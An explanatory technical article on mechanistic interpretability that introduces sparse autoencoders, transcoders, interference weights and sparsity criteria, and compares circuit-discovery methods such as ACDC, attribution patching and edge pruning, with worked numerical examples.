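# Sparse computational graphs as a goal for decomposing neural networks

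## Networks, features and computational graphs

Mechanistic interpretability is machine learning research that tries to recover, from the numbers inside a trained neural network, the procedure the network uses to turn inputs into outputs. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The usual first step is a *decomposition*, which rewrites all or part of the network as a set of simpler units that together reproduce what it does. Most recent decompositions aim to have only a few units active at a time. Several groups have since proposed that each unit should also have few connections to the others, so that a person could follow the computation from one step to the next.

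### What a transformer is made of

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic on lists of numbers. The numbers that change with the input are called *activations*, and the network multiplies them by numbers called *weights*. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The basic unit is the *neuron*, which takes a weighted sum of the activations before it, adds a constant (the *bias*) and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. A common one is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In an ordinary, or *dense*, network, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to thousands of others (OpenAI, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, 2025).

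Most of today's large language models are *transformers*, networks that split text into *tokens* (words or fragments of words) and predict the next one. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage and colleagues call the vector at each token position the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in, so the stream at any depth is the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. The stream does no processing of its own, and all the layers communicate through it.

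Each block contains two layers. If x is the stream at one token position when a block begins, then

x′ = x + (the outputs of the attention heads)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and x″ goes on to the next block.

The *attention layer* moves information between tokens, using several *heads* in parallel. Each head computes a query vector for the current token, and a key vector and a value vector for that token and every earlier one. The better a token's key matches the query, the more of its value the head copies. For example, a head could carry forward which kind of quotation mark opened a string to the place where the string has to close.

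The *MLP layer* (for multilayer perceptron) processes each token position separately. It has a single row of neurons, each of which reads from the stream and writes back to it. There are typically four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the stream becomes crowded. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and all of them pass their results through the stream.

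After the last block, the network turns the stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. *Cross-entropy loss* measures how good those probabilities are. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a lot of text. A model that always gave the right token probability 1 would have a loss of 0. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. Training a language model mostly consists of adjusting the weights to lower this loss. Interpretability researchers also use the loss to test their reconstructions of parts of a network. They replace a part with its reconstruction, run the network again, and see how much the loss has risen.

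### Why one neuron answers to unrelated things

Neurons are often poor units for a decomposition, though they are the obvious choice. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of an image classifier called InceptionV1 and found many that respond to something recognisable, such as a curve at a certain angle or a dog's head. They also found one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Neurons that respond to unrelated things like this are called *polysemantic*, and language models have them too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

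Polysemantic neurons are awkward to label, but their connections are a bigger problem. Olah and colleagues note that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can examine individually.

The leading explanation is *superposition*. Suppose the network represents *features*, each a direction in the space of activations that stands for one property of the input. A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are almost at right angles. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, if it can still function with some overlap between them. Olah and colleagues found an example in InceptionV1, where one layer has a neuron that responds cleanly to cars and the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons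 that mainly detect dogs.

For example, suppose three features are represented by directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, at strength 1, reading along its own direction gives 1, and reading along either of the others gives −0.5. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, so all three results are correct. But if the first and second are both active at strength 1, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1, because the overlap subtracts 0.5 from each. So the arrangement works well only when features rarely occur together.

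Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that a network can learn superposition in training, storing more features than it has dimensions. They built small networks that compress a list of artificial features x into fewer dimensions and then try to recover it by the formula x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W is a matrix of weights and b a bias. One network had five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features were made rarer, it began to store extra ones, which caused interference between features. Without the ReLU, it never stored extra features. The paper cautions that how much of this carries over to real networks is very unclear.

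Superposition is probably not the only reason neurons are polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample. Imagine a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and text in which one of four features A, B, C and D is always present, each equally often and each pointing to a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average cross-entropy of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, although nothing is in superposition. The team also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and still found neurons with mixed meanings. They concluded that forcing a language model to have sparse activations would not give it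 clean neurons, and that it seemed more promising to leave the network unchanged and look for the features after training.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The standard tool for that search is the *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE. It takes an activation vector x from some point in the network and rewrites it as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. There are two steps:

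encode: z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

decode: x̂ = Dz + b

Here E and D are matrices of weights, and b and c are biases. The vector z is much longer than x, with one number per dictionary entry, giving the strength of that feature on this input. The columns of D are the feature directions, so the decoder simply adds up the directions of the active features, each scaled by its strength. (Many papers call the learned entries *latents*.) Training makes x̂ as close to x as it can while keeping most of z at zero, by minimising

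‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in z and λ sets how hard to press for sparsity. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of this kind on an MLP layer with 512 neurons, using dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features.

The penalty also pushes every active feature towards zero, including those that ought to be strong. The *k-sparse* variant avoids this by replacing the penalty with a rule that keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) introduced it for classifying images. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied it to language models, with the encoder z = TopK(E(x − b)) and the reconstruction error as the main training objective. At a given level of sparsity, the k-sparse version reconstructed activations better than the ReLU version, and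 the gap widened with scale. The paper's largest dictionary, trained on activations from GPT-4, had 16 million entries.

The same paper notes in a footnote that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct every possible activation vector perfectly by giving each one its own dictionary entry. Such an SAE would be as sparse as possible but explain nothing. Good reconstruction from few active features is therefore at most a necessary condition for a good decomposition, which is one reason to look for a further requirement.

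A *transcoder* has nearly the same form as an SAE and a different target. An SAE reproduces the vector it receives. A transcoder receives the input of an MLP layer and has to produce that layer's *output*:

z = ReLU(Ex + c)

MLP(x) ≈ Dz + d

A transcoder's training loss is the squared error in predicting the MLP's output, plus the same kind of sparsity penalty on z that an SAE uses. The trained transcoder is a wide, sparsely active substitute for the MLP layer, whereas an SAE gives a new description of the network's activations at one point.

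Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, wanted a substitute for the MLP layer because an SAE feature is usually a mixture of very many neurons. To trace how a feature before the layer affects one after it, a researcher may have to account for all those neurons and the nonlinearity in each. The transcoder's features replace the neurons, and they seem about as easy to interpret as SAE features. Dunefsky et al. judged 50 random features of each kind without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the SAE's. That is a small sample, and finding a pattern in the texts that activate a feature most strongly is a fairly lenient test.

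### Nodes, edges, circuits and ablation

A *computational graph* shows how units produce one another. Its *nodes* are the units, and its *edges* are the direct influences between them.

Picture three units, A, B and C, with an arrow from each to a fourth unit, D. The network is reading computer code. A is active (at 1) when a double quotation mark has opened a string. B is active (also at 1) when that string has already closed. C sits at about 3 on any text whatever. D predicts that a closing quotation mark comes next, and computes

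D = ReLU(2A − 2B + C − 3)

The graph has four nodes and three edges, with weights 2, −2 and 1. Inside an open string, A is 1, B is 0 and C is 3, so D is 2. After the string closes, B rises to 1 and D falls to 0.

To find out which arrows matter, researchers use *ablation*: they replace a unit's activity with a fixed value and see what changes. *Zero ablation* sets the unit to 0. C carries no information about quotation marks and only offsets the −3, yet setting it to 0 inside an open string drops D from 2 to 0, which makes C look essential to detecting them. *Mean ablation* sets the unit to its average over many texts. For C that average is 3, so D does not change. For A it might be 0.2, which lowers D to 0.4. Mean ablation gives the more sensible result in this example.

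Zero ablation can mislead on real networks too. Researchers often score an SAE by putting its reconstruction into the network and measuring how much of the loss it recovers, where 0% is the loss with those activations zeroed and 100% is the loss of the intact network. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues report that their largest SAE scores 98.2%, but that GPT-4 with this SAE inserted predicts text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

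A *circuit* is a subgraph claimed to carry out a particular behaviour. The word comes from Olah and colleagues, who used it for a set of features and the weighted edges between them. For the behaviour "predict the closing mark inside an open string", the circuit in the example could be just A, D and the edge between them. With C frozen at 3 and B at its average, say 0.1, D comes to 1.8, close to the 2 of the full graph. But on texts in which the string has already closed, this circuit still gives 1.8 where the full graph gives 0, so the edge from B must be included as well. A circuit is therefore defined relative to a set of inputs, and a narrow set can make the mechanism look simpler than it is.

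A claimed circuit should pass two tests. Freezing everything outside it should leave the behaviour intact, and removing only the circuit should destroy the behaviour. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) apply both tests in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They use mean ablation to freeze everything outside the circuit, but say that mean ablation is an imperfect measure of whether a circuit shows what the network does.

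The number of nodes and edges in a circuit depends on what counts as one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues use the finest grain available. A node is one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to a single dimension of the stream, and an edge is a single nonzero weight. A neuron that reads from one dimension and writes to another therefore counts as three nodes and two edges. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses the features of a kind of transcoder as its main nodes. Its edges are the linear effects of one node on another for a given prompt, so a feature's activity is the sum of its incoming edges once that sum passes a threshold. Others define an edge as a derivative.

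The graphs of Ameisen and colleagues also show why having few active units may not be enough. Only about a hundred features are active at each token, yet the graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges. After pruning removes what has little influence on the output, a typical graph still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) observe that nothing in SAE training encourages few connections, and propose training for them directly. When activity is sparse, a researcher can see which units matter on a given input. If the connections were sparse too, the researcher could see how the network computed each of those units from earlier ones.

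## Why sparse features can still be densely connected

### Counting the live connections

Suppose a layer has one k-sparse SAE on its input and another on its output, each with 32,000 features and k = 32. On any token, 32 input features and 32 output features are active. Each active input feature can affect each active output feature, so a researcher has 32 × 32 = 1,024 connections to follow. This is far fewer than the roughly one billion possible pairs, and Farnik and colleagues rely on the reduction to make their calculations feasible. But keeping only the 32 largest entries on each side does not make any of the 1,024 connections weak.

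To see what sets the strength of one connection, suppose the layer just multiplies its input by a matrix W. The input dictionary rewrites the input x as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

where zⱼ is the strength of input feature j and dⱼ is its decoder direction. The output dictionary scores its own feature i by taking the dot product of Wx with that feature's encoder direction eᵢ and adding a bias. Substituting the sum for x gives

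scoreᵢ = (eᵢᵀWd₁)z₁ + (eᵢᵀWd₂)z₂ + … + a constant

so the connection from input feature j to output feature i has strength

Cᵢⱼ = eᵢᵀWdⱼ

This is zero only if Wdⱼ is exactly orthogonal to eᵢ. Ordinary SAE training cannot optimize for that because it fits each dictionary separately, so neither loss contains both eᵢ and dⱼ.

An MLP layer also has a nonlinearity, so the connection strengths change from token to token. To account for this, Farnik and colleagues replace W with W₂SW₁, where W₁ and W₂ are the weights into and out of the neurons and S is a diagonal matrix containing the slope of each neuron's activation function at its current input. They point out that nothing in this setup produces exact zeros among the active pairs, so they count values close to zero instead.

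### How overlap fills the matrix

Superposition makes the connections nonzero even when W is the identity matrix and the layer only copies its input. Ideally, each output feature would then connect only to the matching input feature. But 32,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions cannot all be orthogonal. If they are random unit vectors, the dot product of any two is zero on average, with a typical size of 1/√1000, or about 0.03.

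An output feature whose counterpart is inactive should have a score of 0, but it picks up a little from each of the 32 active features. These contributions have random signs and partly cancel, so if the active features all have strength 1, the total is about √32 × 0.032 ≈ 0.18.

The copying still works fairly well. If each output feature switches on when its score passes 0.7, and the overlaps behave like independent random numbers, one or two of the 32,000 features will switch on wrongly, and one or two of the 32 that should be on will stay off. All 1,024 live connections are nonzero, though the 32 between counterparts contribute nearly all the useful signal.

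Training cannot shrink these overlaps much. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026), a survey of the theory, gives a lower bound of d(d − m)/m on the sum of squared overlaps among d unit directions in m dimensions, taken over all ordered pairs. For 32,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap is therefore at least 0.0311, compared with 0.0316 for random directions.

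Training can determine which features overlap. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) trained a small network on two groups of features that never occur together, and found that the weights between the groups varied more than the weights within them. Overlap between features that never occur together does no harm. The 0.18 figure is therefore an estimate for unrelated features, and a trained network may do better on real text.

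Olah, Turner and Conerly call the unwanted connections *interference weights*, and argue that they would remain even if a researcher had found exactly the right features. In their simplest model, which compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and tries to recover them, two training runs from different random starts matched in their real connections but not in their interference weights. In a second model, which performed a more complicated computation on its features, real connections and interference weights overlapped in size, so size alone could not fully separate them. Their note is informal, and they describe its results as preliminary.

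*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) adds some evidence that such connections can increase a model's loss. It describes a learned ranking of the 128 × 128 feature connections in a toy model of this kind. Setting all but the top-ranked connections to zero gave a lower loss than leaving the model intact.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes a similar case in a trained one-layer transformer completing the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the token "E" has to follow "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" goes to the output token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other paths through the network outweigh it, so it has little effect on the prediction. A researcher who relied on the largest weights would mistake it for part of the mechanism.

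### What counts as a missing connection

Anyone who wants a decomposition with few connections has to decide when a connection is absent. Researchers use three criteria. For an input xⱼ and an output yᵢ, they are:

- the weight is zero, wᵢⱼ = 0, which holds on every input;
- the derivative is near zero on this input, |∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ| < ε;
- the contribution is near zero on this input, |xⱼ · ∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ| < ε.

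The researcher picks the cutoff ε, which is a small number. The derivative is the rate at which y changes when x changes slightly, and the contribution is that rate multiplied by how active x is. A network has *weight sparsity* if most of its weights are zero. On a given input, it has *Jacobian sparsity* if most derivatives are near zero (the Jacobian is the table of all the derivatives), and *attribution sparsity* if a few contributions account for nearly all of the output. For a single neuron, a zero weight guarantees a zero derivative, and a zero derivative guarantees a zero contribution, but neither converse holds.

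Consider a neuron with two inputs:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5)

Both weights are 1, so by the weight criterion there are two connections whatever the input.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | y | Derivatives | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| (0, 1.6) | 0.1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.6 |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

At (1, 0) the sum inside the ReLU is −0.5, so y is 0. A slight change to either input leaves the sum negative, so both derivatives are 0. But y still depends on x₁ and x₂, because raising x₂ to 1 brings y to 0.5. If the inputs are always 0 or 1, this neuron is an AND gate, and its derivatives are 0 on three of the four possible inputs.

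At (0, 1.6) the sum is 0.1, and the derivative with respect to each input is 1. But x₁ is 0, so x₂ contributes all of the output. A graph of contributions therefore has one edge here, while a graph of derivatives has two. Contributions are better for explaining what produced this output, and derivatives are better for predicting the effect of a small change.

Neither necessarily matches the effect of ablation. At (1, 1) each input contributes 1, but setting either to 0 lowers y by only 0.5, because the ReLU's output can't go below zero.

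How cases like these are counted depends on each method's conventions. Farnik and colleagues apply the k-sparse rule to the input features inside the function they differentiate, so an inactive input has a derivative of zero by construction, and x₁ would count as disconnected at (0, 1.6). Ameisen and colleagues use contributions and differentiate the output feature's score before its threshold applies. At (1, 0) that would make x₁'s contribution 1, but their graphs include only active features, so y would not appear. Both methods leave out the near miss at (1, 0), where y was one input away from switching on.

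Near misses are common in real dictionaries. To check how well derivatives predict larger changes, Farnik and colleagues subtracted 1 from the strength of an input feature (the median strength is 2.5) and measured the change in an output feature. In Pythia-70M, a very small public language model, the derivative was about right for 97.5% of active pairs. In another 2.1%, the derivative was near zero but the change was large, usually because the output feature was close to the point where it switches on or off. With 1,024 active pairs per token, that is about 21 pairs, or two for every three active input features.

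Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested this more directly, using five public pairs of k-sparse SAEs on successive layers. Setting one active feature in the earlier SAE to zero changed which features the later SAE selected in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that entered or left the selection accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in feature strengths, on average. A graph of derivatives computed beforehand holds the original selection fixed, so it cannot show these changes. The results are roughly what one would expect from the 2.1%, although Li removed features entirely and studied whole transformer blocks instead of MLP layers.

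Part of the problem comes from the k-sparse rule. A feature that barely enters the top k jumps from 0 to about the cutoff, however small the change that got it there. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, where strengths rise smoothly from zero, features that crossed zero accounted for only 5% of the squared change. Li also built a corrected graph, which predicts every score and then picks the top k again. It was far better at predicting the next layer's features. But when Li wrote those predictions back into the model, they were worse than the ordinary graph's at predicting how the output would change on a test of subject-verb agreement. So some of the connections that derivatives miss may come from the dictionaries and have little to do with the network.

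The choice of units also matters. Suppose a researcher records x₁ in units a tenth of the size, so every value is ten times larger. The weight on x₁ and the derivative with respect to x₁ both drop to 0.1, and a cutoff of 0.2 would now remove the connection, although the neuron is the same. The contribution is still 10 × 0.1 = 1, but it would change if y were in different units.

A commenter raised a version of this objection to *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik's forum post presenting the method. If training only shrank an MLP's output, more derivatives would fall below any fixed cutoff, and the Jacobian would look sparser even though only the scale of the derivatives had changed. Farnik largely agreed, and thought it more promising to first divide the derivatives by a measure that depends mostly on the largest ones.

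Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse transformers, distinguishes three properties in a short post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. Activation sparsity means that each feature is active only occasionally, circuit sparsity means that most features have no connection to most others, and weight sparsity means that most weights are zero. Circuit sparsity is the goal here, and Gao treats weight sparsity and the Jacobian method of Farnik and colleagues as two ways of getting it. Weights that are exactly zero avoid the question of units, and in Gao's view they also make it certain that the connections are sparse and free of interference. However, models with such weights are very expensive to train.

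Gao adds that weight sparsity implies circuit sparsity provided that the network's own neurons and residual stream channels are the features. Otherwise, features can be densely connected even when the weights are sparse. Suppose a random 99% of the weights between two layers are zero, but each feature is spread over 20 neurons. A feature in one layer and a feature in the next then have 20 × 20 = 400 weights between their neurons, of which about four are nonzero. The chance that all 400 are zero is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2%, so nearly every pair of features is still connected.

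### Whether understanding requires few connections

Farnik and colleagues argue for sparse connections by comparing two Python functions, one with 5 arguments and one with 32,000. They say nobody could reason about the second, so variables must have relatively few connections as well as being interpretable. Computational sparsity therefore seems to be a prerequisite for interpretability. In a post, Farnik goes further and argues that understanding a system requires breaking it into pieces that each depend on a few others. If each piece depends on 100,000 others and there is no simpler way to write it, a more capable AI system would not help, because its explanation would be just as tangled. Farnik describes this part of the argument as speculation, and calls computational sparsity necessary but not sufficient.

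The figure of 32,000 overstates the contrast on any one token, where an output feature has at most 32 active inputs. A function with 32 arguments is hard to read, but not impossible. The larger number applies only if different tokens use different connections and these add up over a lot of text.

Farnik's post is right that sparse connections are not enough to make a network understandable. Engineers can build any digital circuit from two-input NAND gates. A processor's wiring diagram drawn that way would have about as few connections per node as a graph can have, but it would be close to useless for working out what program was running. The nodes have to mean something too, which is why Farnik wants interpretable nodes as well as few edges. A sparse graph can also misrepresent what the network does.

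The claim that sparse connections are necessary for a short explanation is harder to defend. A function that averages 32,000 numbers depends on all of them, but one line explains it because every number has the same weight. *Compressed Computation* (2025) gives a trained example, a small network that computes the AND of pairs of its inputs. Each answer is a linear combination of many neurons, so the circuit is dense. Still, the weights from inputs to neurons take only two values, and the explanation is short because the individual connections hardly matter. The inputs are spread over the neurons almost as if at random, which gives the neurons a mix of response patterns, and a suitable combination of those patterns approximates any given AND. When the first layer was kept frozen at random values, training found a similar pattern of weights for reading out the answers.

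Both examples become sparse when drawn differently. An average can be drawn as a long chain of two-number additions, and each AND depends on just two of the original inputs, so a graph that skipped the neurons would have two edges per AND. Farnik could reply that this is enough, since the post requires only that some such "lens" exist. But this requirement is very weak, because with unlimited intermediate nodes, anything a computer can calculate has a sparse graph, such as the NAND diagram. The claim has real content only once we specify what can count as a node, and then dense but regular computations like the average are counterexamples.

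A narrower argument is stronger. When the weights into a feature follow no pattern, an explanation has to account for each one, so a feature with 32 unrelated inputs takes about six times as much explaining as a feature with 5. How often this happens in real networks is an empirical question. Turner and colleagues rewrote their one-layer model as connections between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs, which turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million connections. Deleting 70% of these raised the loss by only about 0.01. But in a random sample, nearly half of the connections lowered the loss at least slightly, and they estimate that keeping all the helpful ones would leave tens of millions to interpret. They suspect the cause is their choice of units, since the same model can be dense in one set of units and sparse in another.

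## Searching a trained network for small circuits

A language model may have tens of millions of connections that matter, but any one task might need only a few of them. One approach to sparse graphs therefore searches the trained network, without changing it, for a small circuit that performs a chosen task, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Researchers had already worked out what some tiny networks do on every input, but *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes this as intractable for language models, which is why people study them one behaviour at a time.

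### Deleting edges one at a time

Conmy and colleagues set out the procedure that earlier researchers had followed by hand. It starts with a behaviour to explain. For example, GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. To study this, a researcher needs prompts that bring out the behaviour and corrupted versions that don't, such as sentences in which the war begins in 1501 and almost any ending will do. The researcher also needs a metric, here the probability the model gives to numbers above 17 minus the probability it gives to the other numbers. Finally, the researcher chooses the nodes of the graph. With attention heads and MLP layers as nodes, GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges.

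The algorithm ACDC (for Automatic Circuit Discovery) then does the searching:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store every activation.
2. Start at the output node. For each edge coming into it, replace what the edge carries with the stored corrupted value and run the model on the ordinary prompts.
3. Measure how far the output probabilities now are from the intact model's, using the *KL divergence*, which is zero when the two match. If the replacement raises it by less than a threshold τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
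4. Move back to the next node and repeat, leaving earlier deletions in place.

An activation can be ablated by setting it to zero, to its mean, or to its value on another input. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a collection of circuit-search tools, reports that the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods.

On the Greater-Than task above, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand, and together they covered all five kinds of component in that circuit.

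Testing edges one at a time can mislead when components back each other up. Suppose two heads copy the same name to the output, and either is enough. Deleting the first head's edge changes almost nothing, so ACDC drops it. The task then depends on the second head, so its edge stays. The resulting circuit includes only one of the two heads, and the order of the tests determines which. Conmy and colleagues found that the order affected the result in one experiment. They also found that ACDC tended to miss components that work against the correct answer, and that its results depended heavily on the settings and the metric.

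ACDC is also slow, because every test needs another run of the model. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues timed it on GPT-2 Small at more than five hours for 200 examples in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024).

### Faster searches

*Attribution patching* estimates the effect of every replacement at once. If L is the metric and e is what an edge carries, then

change in L ≈ (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

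where the derivative comes from the run on the ordinary prompt. One backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for all the edges, so the whole calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this to edges and kept the k edges with the largest estimated effects.

The estimate is exact only if the metric responds linearly. In the earlier quotation-mark example, D = ReLU(2A − 2B + C − 3). Inside an open string, changing C from 3 to 0 lowers D from 2 to 0. The derivative with respect to C is 1, so attribution patching predicts a change of −3. This is too large because D stops falling at zero. A common improvement, *integrated gradients*, averages the derivative over points between the two values of C. The derivative is 1 when C is above 1 and 0 when C is below 1, so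 the average is ⅔ and the estimate is −3 × ⅔ = −2, which is correct. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still uses a version of this for large-scale analysis.

Attribution patching's linear estimates can be inaccurate in real networks. Syed and colleagues compared them with the effects of actual replacement in a small model that completes code documentation. The two were only weakly related (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice as large as the actual effects. Even so, attribution patching matched the hand-made circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Syed and colleagues suggest using it first to discard most edges, then running ACDC on the rest.

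Bhaskar and colleagues asked instead whether the circuits could do the task. In this task, called *indirect object identification* (IOI), the model reads a sentence in which John and Mary go out and Mary gives something to someone, and it has to answer "John". They had each method keep about 1,100 edges. ACDC's circuit had a KL divergence of 0.92 from the full model, and attribution patching's had 3.47. Both did worse than picking one of the two names at random, which would give about 0.69. So a method can be good at finding the edges that people found and still produce a circuit that fails at the task.

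Their own method, *edge pruning*, treats the search as a training problem. Each edge from node j to node i gets a mask z between 0 and 1, and node i receives

Σⱼ [zⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) ỹⱼ]

where yⱼ is node j's ordinary output and ỹⱼ its output on the corrupted prompt. The network's weights stay fixed. Training changes only the masks, keeping the output close to the full model's while pushing most masks to 0, and at the end the algorithm rounds each mask to 0 or 1. Because training adjusts all the masks together, it can take account of how edges interact. Masks on edges alone did not reach high sparsity, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a mask for each node that removes all its outgoing edges at once.

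At the same size, the IOI circuit from edge pruning had a KL divergence of 0.25. The method also matched one of ACDC's circuits with 2.65 times fewer edges. It scaled to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.87 million edges, though this took 32 high-end GPUs. When instructed to evaluate expressions such as "not False and True", the full model was right 82% of the time, and a circuit of 1,041 edges was right 79% of the time. When the prompt contained worked examples instead, the full model was right 89% of the time, and a circuit of 1,464 edges was right 87% of the time.

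### When a circuit counts as found

A successful circuit is small, sufficient for the task and necessary for it. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, score sufficiency as

faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m(C) is the metric when everything outside the circuit C is mean-ablated, m(M) is the metric for the whole model, and m(∅) is the metric with everything ablated. To test necessity, they ablate only the circuit and apply the same formula. A perfect circuit would have a faithfulness of 1 and score 0 on the necessity test. Suppose the whole model scores 4 and the fully ablated model scores 0. If the circuit alone scores 3, its faithfulness is 0.75. If the model without the circuit scores 0.4, the necessity test gives 0.1.

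Recent studies often check more than this. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) also compares its circuits with randomly chosen edges, repeats the search on different samples, and tries the circuits on related tasks. Researchers can't learn what a circuit is doing from these checks alone. Bhaskar and colleagues looked closely at only a small region of their CodeLlama circuits, and they warn that a circuit can match the model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model produces them.

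### Features as nodes

Part of the difficulty is that an attention head or an MLP layer does many unrelated things. Marks and colleagues replaced these nodes with SAE features. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M, and wrote each activation vector as

x = (sum of active features) + bias + ε(x)

where ε(x) is whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Keeping ε(x) as a node means that the new graph still computes exactly what the model does. They then estimated the effect of every node with integrated gradients, kept those above a threshold, and did something similar for the edges.

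Marks and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement, for example whether the model continues "The parents" with "are" or "is". On average over four sentence types, fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the model's performance, while recovering even half took about 1,500 nodes when the nodes were neurons. The comparison is somewhat biased toward features, because a single error node can carry a whole vector's worth of information. To get a circuit small enough to label by hand for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", they raised the threshold, which left 86 nodes with a faithfulness of only 0.21. That circuit was still readable. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of a phrase or clause that modifies the subject, and others promote the matching verb form.

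Interpretable nodes can also help correct a classifier. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They examined the 67 features in its circuit and removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to the job. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy rose from 62% to 88.5%. When they tried the same with neurons, almost none were interpretable enough to judge.

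The large gap in circuit size between features and neurons has not held up. The "neurons" of Marks and colleagues included the coordinates of the vectors that layers write to the stream, and each coordinate mixes many of an MLP's actual neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the MLP neurons themselves and got circuits about 100 times smaller than with MLP outputs. It also switched to an attribution method called RelP, which replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same result on the current input, and then takes derivatives. With both changes, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model than Pythia-70M, were almost perfectly sufficient and necessary on the same agreement tasks, and public SAEs no longer had an advantage.

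### One graph per prompt

Ameisen and colleagues explain a single prediction on a single prompt instead of a whole task. They build a *replacement model* that replaces the MLP neurons with the features of a cross-layer transcoder (a transcoder whose features can write to several later layers). When the replacement model was run on its own, its most likely next token matched the original model's only about half the time, on prompts chosen to exclude easy cases. So for each prompt they add error terms that exactly make up the difference. They also hold the attention patterns and the normalisation factors (which rescale the stream before each layer) at their values from the original run.

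With those steps frozen, each feature's direct effect on another is linear, so each edge is a contribution as defined earlier, the first feature's activity times a derivative. The graph starts from the prompt's tokens and the error terms and ends at the predicted token. Because attention is frozen, the graph cannot explain why the model attended where it did.

To prune this graph, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the sum over all its paths to the output. If the output gets 0.6 of its input from one feature, and that feature gets half of its own input from a certain token, this path adds 0.3 to the token's influence. With the scaled edges in a matrix A, a single calculation covers paths of every length:

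A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

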